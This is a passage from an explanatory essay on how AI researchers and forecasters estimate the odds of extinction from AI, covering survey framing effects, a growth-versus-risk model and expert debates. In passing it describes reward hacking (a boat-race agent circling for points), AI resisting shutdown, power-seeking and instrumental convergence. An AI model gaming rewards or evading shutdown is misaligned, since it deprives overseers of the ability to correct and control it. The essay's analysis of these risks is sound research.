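The medians fit less well. With a w of 0.75, even someone who thought extinction impossible would answer 12.5% on a two-category question. But at least half the respondents to the first and third versions answered 5% or less, and the median on the five-outcome question was also 5%. So most researchers can't have shifted their answers a quarter of the way towards an even split on both questions. A minority who shifted theirs much further could have raised the mean without changing the median.

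The second version shows that the answers depend on more than the number of categories. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its mean was about three percentage points higher and its median was twice as high. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with a mean of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Naming a specific cause may make the catastrophe easier to imagine. The three-point difference is almost half of the gap that the model is supposed to explain.

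Other differences between the questions complicate the comparison. The five-outcome question assumes HLMI and gives extinction only as an example, so its answers should be higher than those on extinction. They were lower, and a difference in meaning doesn't easily explain the gap. But some researchers might not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad, for example if they imagine benevolent machines governing well. AI Impacts also asked about extinction at the end of the survey, after about half the respondents had rated their concern about a list of AI dangers.

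AI Impacts concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust across the questions, which is a fair description of the answers. The means vary more, so a journalist could use the same survey to report that researchers on average give something like extinction a 9% chance or a 19% chance, depending on the question.

### The odds of being struck by lightning

Wording had a much larger effect in a study by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the study, describe the participants as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When participants answered in percentages, their median estimate was 2%.

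In a follow-up survey, Karger and colleagues first showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1-in-X". Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

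If AI researchers' answers shifted as much, their median would fall from 5% to about 1 in 12 million, and hardly anyone would cite it to legislators. Grace and colleagues treat the result as an extreme example of how much framing can matter, and say some version of the effect might apply to their own respondents.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so its results can't show which change mattered. The examples may have anchored people's answers, since the typical answer was quite close to the odds of a baby becoming president. The format may also have mattered, because people who answer in percentages tend to think of whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. Giving some people the rare examples in percentages and others everyday examples in the 1-in-X format would separate the two explanations.

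AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its survey. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels they should enter a whole number would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded versions of one in a million. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that has found the effect, and that nobody has shown the tiny numbers to be more accurate.

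The point about whole numbers is good but incomplete. Partition dependence, the tendency to lean towards an even split between the listed outcomes, could also move a person's answer from almost zero to 5% on the five-outcome question. But the same lean would give 12.5% on the extinction questions, so it doesn't explain why the median there was also 5%.

AI Impacts also argues that people who think about AI risk will eventually come across the odds of other rare events. If such comparisons changed minds, those who had thought about it most should give the lowest estimates, but they don't. On the extinction questions, the median among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of advanced AI was 5%, the same as for the whole group. A one-off survey can't show whether the thinking or the worry came first, which weakens this argument.

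Ding and Feldman's IBM question illustrates how people use percentages when they can work out the rough odds. The chance that one particular stock out of 30 has the best day is about 3%. Participants who saw the wording that suggested 30 possibilities gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 18%. Answers to the first extinction question were similar, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

The resemblance is probably a coincidence, but it shows that the mean answer can be in the high teens even when no one has evidence of a serious risk. The median was within a factor of two of the right answer, which is weak evidence against the idea that percentages greatly inflate all estimates. We can't infer much from either observation about an event with odds of one in a million.

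The lower number in Karger and colleagues' study may not be the better one either. The odds of dying from lightning come from long records of lightning deaths. There are no such records for extinction caused by AI, so someone who puts its probability at 1 in 30 million is claiming to know a great deal about why it won't happen. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a forum comment on FRI's plans to study the problem, suggests asking people to compare risks instead.

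### Fives, tens and fifties

Round numbers affect the medians and also the count of people who expect both extremes. Many respondents apparently wrote 5% for the extremely bad outcome. Some may have meant one in twenty, while others may have meant "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" and could as easily have written 2%.

Answers of exactly 5% matter because 5% is also the usual threshold for taking an outcome seriously. If everyone who gave that answer had written 4% instead, the share who gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to little more than 38%, though few people would have meaningfully changed their minds about AI. A threshold of 7% or 8% would avoid the problem, because hardly anyone answers with those numbers.

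An answer of 50% can also be ambiguous, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Surveys can therefore contain more answers of 50% than people's beliefs would justify, an excess researchers call the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people on how to communicate expert judgments, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found a smaller blip when they presented probabilities as numbers, or as words and numbers together, than when they used words alone. Their participants were interpreting other people's probabilities, so the result is only mildly reassuring about a survey in which AI researchers enter their own.

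A respondent who has no idea answers 50% on an extinction question, and would probably put 20% on each outcome in the five-outcome question. If one respondent in ten answered this way, they would add 5 points to the mean for extinction and 2 points to the mean for the extremely bad outcome, but barely change either median. A model in which some respondents answer this way fits the survey better than one in which everyone leans equally towards the even split.

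But this can't be the whole explanation. To account for the full 7.2-point gap between the first extinction question and the five-outcome question, about 24% of respondents would have to answer this way. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers to the first extinction question spans 19 points. Since the median was 5%, three quarters of respondents must have answered 24% or less. Nearly everyone else would then have to have written exactly 50%, rather than, say, 30% or 80%.

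People who have no idea how to answer the five-outcome question, and so put 20% on each outcome, would also count as expecting both extremes. They would pass every threshold discussed so far. Raising the threshold to 10% would exclude small numbers that people add out of politeness, but not these answers.

### Whether quantitative training helps

AI researchers work with probabilities far more than most people, and many of them build systems that output probability distributions. Grace and colleagues suggest that this experience might reduce the effect of example odds. It probably helps with percentages below 1%, which machine learning researchers encounter all the time.

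But the same survey contains clear evidence that training doesn't remove the effects of wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others for the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

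The gap was larger still when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047, but the date they gave for the same chance of automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and two other specific jobs, which may have made respondents think of obstacles to automation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the difference.

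Grace and colleagues also found that 196 respondents, about 7% of all participants, broke a basic rule of probability by giving an event a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one. Many of these were probably slips by people who knew the rule but were hurrying through a survey that takes a quarter of an hour.

Even people with experience in a task can seemingly be influenced by how the options are grouped. Ding and Feldman describe a study in which people chose job applicants from a list grouped by a characteristic such as gender, nationality or university. People chose a more varied set of applicants on whichever characteristic the list was grouped by, and so did experienced human resources professionals.

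Statistical training teaches people how to combine and update probabilities, but not what probabilities to start from when they have little evidence. AI researchers know a lot about how current systems work and much less about what HLMI would do to humanity over centuries. On a question like that, the number of outcomes listed could affect their answers about as much as anyone else's.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people still leaned towards the even split when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

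A future survey could measure the effect on researchers directly by showing a random half of them a longer list. For example, it could divide the three middle outcomes into eight and leave the two extremes unchanged. With ten categories and a w of 0.75, the even split would contribute 2.5 points to each extreme instead of 5, so answers for both should fall. Researchers who reported only their beliefs would give the same answers for the two extremes whichever list they saw.

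## The reasons researchers and forecasters give for their estimates

Interviews and long debates reveal more than questionnaires about how people arrive at their estimates, because participants have to defend their views. Many researchers turn out to accept parts of an argument that would make it reasonable to expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms, but they have said much more about the harms.

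### One cause for both extremes

An AI system that could do a century of science in a year might cure most diseases. The same abilities could help someone design a plague, or help the system overpower the people running it. According to the common-cause argument, anyone who comes to think AI will be that powerful should raise their estimates of how likely both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are.

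The argument's first premise is that very capable AI would make extremely good outcomes possible. The second is that the same abilities would do enormous damage if someone misused them or people lost control of the system. The third is that researchers disagree about how much such AI would change the world.

Some algebra shows when hope and fear would rise together. Let q be the probability a researcher gives to HLMI transforming the world, a the probability that such a transformation would be extremely good, and b the probability that it would be extremely bad. If extreme outcomes require a transformation, the researcher's answers to the five-outcome question are:

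extremely good = q × a

extremely bad = q × b

Suppose two researchers agree that a is 50% and b is 25%. The first puts q at 20%, which gives a 10% chance of the extremely good outcome and a 5% chance of the extremely bad one. The second puts q at 80%, which gives 40% and 20%. The second researcher's estimates are higher for both outcomes because of the higher q, and need not reflect any particular feeling about AI.

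Researchers can also disagree about a and b, which usually pushes hope and fear in opposite directions. If q is unrelated to a and b across researchers, then on a logarithmic scale:

cov(log good, log bad) = var(log q) + cov(log a, log b)

The first term on the right is never negative. The second is negative if people who think a transformation would go well also think it less likely to go badly. So disagreement about q is one source of the differences in spread that make hope and fear rise together.

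The five-outcome question already assumes HLMI, so respondents who disagree about q disagree about what happens after HLMI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument for this about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents also estimated the probability of dramatically faster technological progress after HLMI, with a median of 20% for two years after and 80% for 30 years after.

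Most respondents therefore seem to accept that HLMI would eventually change a great deal. Researchers could also use the published answers to test the common-cause argument directly. If the argument is right, respondents who think an intelligence explosion is more likely should give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

### A model of the trade-off

Jones (2023) writes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that existential risk and great gains in living standards are correlated, because the AI most likely to deliver the gains also seems most likely to be dangerous. He then asks how much risk would be worth taking.

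In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ of human extinction. After T years:

consumption = c₀e^(gT)

probability of survival = e^(−δT)

In Jones's model, each additional year of using advanced AI brings extra growth but risks everyone's life. Society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones puts this value at about 6 in the United States today, based on a year of life being worth around $250,000 and average yearly consumption of around $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for further consumption.

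Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never start.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk of extinction would be 4%.

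In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, depending on what the AI would deliver if everyone survived.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

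If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because a very rich person gains little from becoming richer. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life.

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about whether to build advanced AI. The survey's median probability for the extremely bad outcome is 5%. With γ at 2, that risk is slightly too high to accept if AI brings only growth, but easily acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. This may be part of why researchers are so divided over whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

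The model also suggests a limit to the common-cause argument, because past a certain point, using AI for longer makes the good outcome larger but less likely. Suppose an "extremely good" outcome means becoming at least ten times richer, which takes 23 years at 10% growth, and δ is 1%. Someone who expects society to run the AI for five years should give the extremely good outcome a probability of 0% and extinction 5%. If they expect 40 years, both probabilities rise, to 67% and 33%. If they expect 80 years, the probability of extinction rises further to 55%, but that of the extremely good outcome falls to 45%.

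Jones assumed in his model that the gains and the risk have a common cause, so none of this is evidence that they do. He also calls his two values for δ "completely made up".

### Capability without catastrophe

The common-cause argument shows that great capability makes both extremes possible, but it doesn't show how likely either is. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe might never do so, just as surgeons could easily kill their patients but hardly ever want to.

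The argument that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe depends on further premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets these out for the case where AI takes control of society's main decisions. A system can be very intelligent and still have goals that are bad for people. Almost any open-ended goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. People would have to get its goals right before it took control, because they could not correct it afterwards. Whether AI brings abundance or extinction in this case depends on alignment, meaning how well its goals fit with human flourishing.

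In the algebra above, views about alignment affect a and b, while views about capability affect q. Growiec and Prettner mention a third group, often economists, who consider both the hopes of explosive growth and the fears of extinction greatly exaggerated. This group's view fits the common-cause argument, since someone who doubts that AI will be so powerful should lower both estimates.

Many AI researchers take the alignment problem seriously. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

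Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance.

### Interviews with AI researchers

Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML about their views on AI. The first email didn't mention risks from advanced AI, so researchers worried about those risks had no special reason to agree to an interview. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

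Gates began by asking researchers about AI's biggest benefits and risks. The benefits they named were mostly ones such as better health, self-driving cars and higher productivity. The risks ranged from unfair algorithms to another "AI winter", a long stall in progress. Most of the researchers had never thought about what the world might look like in 50 years, and few seem to have already worked out a view of either extreme. Gates doesn't report whether those with bigger hopes also had bigger fears.

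Gates then presented two arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended. For example, designers once trained an AI to win a boat race by rewarding it for points, and it went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, because a system that is switched off can't achieve its goal.

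Many interviewees accepted the first argument, partly because current systems already have this problem, but they were more reluctant to accept the second. Some said that designers would test systems before release, or that people could physically stop a dangerous one. Others expected ordinary progress to solve the alignment problem, or thought that AI's goals didn't need to match ours perfectly.

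In the full series of 97 interviews, 75% of participants said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive. Participants who found either argument valid were quite likely to expect AGI, while those who expected AGI were only somewhat more likely to find the arguments valid. We would expect this pattern if people think catastrophe requires great capability but doesn't automatically follow from it. However, the pattern also arises partly because more participants expected AGI than accepted the arguments.

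The interviews took place in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Participants who thought AGI would never arrive most often said they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it, a reason that is probably much less convincing now.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he invited. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections from Gates's interviews. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drive to survive.

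The two views imply different answers about alignment, so which one a researcher holds should affect how much benefit and harm they expect. Researchers who hold different views may also have different expectations about AI capability. AI safety researchers, who mostly held the agent view, agreed more than other experts that existing methods could produce AGI, and disagreed more that AGI is too far away to worry about. But there were only about ten of these safety researchers, and many came from a single fellowship programme.

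None of the survey's nine statements was about benefits, so the results can't show whether people who see AI as an agent expect more or less good from it than people who see it as a tool.

Field thinks much of the scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like survival and resources. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. As in the AI Impacts survey, it is also unclear whether experts became worried before or after reading about safety research.

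He also randomly assigned each expert one of four texts and asked for their views before and after they read it. One was a vivid and emotional account of the near future of AI, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

Field did not find that the vivid text raised researchers' concern more than the news article did, which is weak evidence against the argument that their estimates come from dread. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so he could have detected only a large effect. He also asked participants whether they agreed with statements, rather than asking them for probabilities.

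Little evidence links the early arrival of advanced AI to both extremes. The University College London survey found hints of a similar link among researchers who considered AGI inevitable. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated when AGI would arrive and the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher probability, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and could be due to chance. The organisers didn't ask for the probability of an extremely good outcome.

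### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been unusually accurate. Grace and colleagues report both groups' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
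| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', though the interval around it is wide. The experts' median isn't directly comparable with the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because the tournament question had a deadline and didn't assume that HLMI would exist.

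In April and May 2023, FRI followed the tournament with a smaller project to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group and the sceptics hardly changed each other's minds. The median probability they gave for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a nearly permanent collapse of civilization, fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk, a development outside the debate.

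Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap remained. The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid deactivation. FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

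The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

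The common-cause argument applies only to the first of these disagreements, the one about capability. Someone who expects superhuman AI sooner has reason to expect both more good and more harm by 2100. But someone who thinks such AI would rarely develop dangerous goals has reason to expect more good and less harm.

### What surviving a debate shows

The debate is some evidence that the concerned group's estimates were more than first reactions. If about one extra second per rating could weaken the inverse link in the time-pressure experiment, 31 hours of work should have greatly changed an estimate based only on a first reaction.

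But a dislike of AI could easily last through eight weeks of debate, since people are good at finding fault with arguments they don't want to accept. The sceptics' estimates also lasted, so if lasting through a debate showed that an estimate came from sound reasoning, it would show this for both 20% and 0.12%.

Better evidence comes from a question about the next thousand years, which covered both extinction and outcomes such as AI halving the human population or making people very unhappy. The median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. If the concerned group had a general dread of AI, it should have been much more pessimistic on this question too. The two groups nearly agreed, which suggests that their dispute about 2100 was largely about speed and about extinction in particular.

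The sceptics and the concerned group may have been further apart on the thousand-year question than their answers suggest. The question split bad outcomes into several categories, and people tend to give an outcome a higher total probability when it is split this way. This effect, called partition dependence, could have raised the sceptics' total more than the concerned group's.

People may also come up with reasons after they have reached a conclusion. Only about 39% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, so many of them were probably answering the arguments for the first time. A reply that someone thinks of on the spot can't be the reason for an opinion they already held. Some opinions were also not firmly held. Of the 30 participants in the full series who said that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it in the same interview.

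Others may have learned their reasons from colleagues. FRI found that both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected to change their estimates considerably if their peers changed theirs. This can be sensible, because a trusted colleague may have changed their mind in response to new evidence. But FRI recruited the concerned group through its funder's staff and the effective altruism community, where people read many of the same books and essays. Eleven similar estimates from such a group are much weaker evidence than eleven independent ones.

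This is probably less of a problem for the AI Impacts surveys. Few of Field's experts knew the main ideas in AI safety, which suggests that most AI researchers haven't learned a standard case for catastrophe. Their estimates are probably more independent than the concerned group's, but less carefully thought through.
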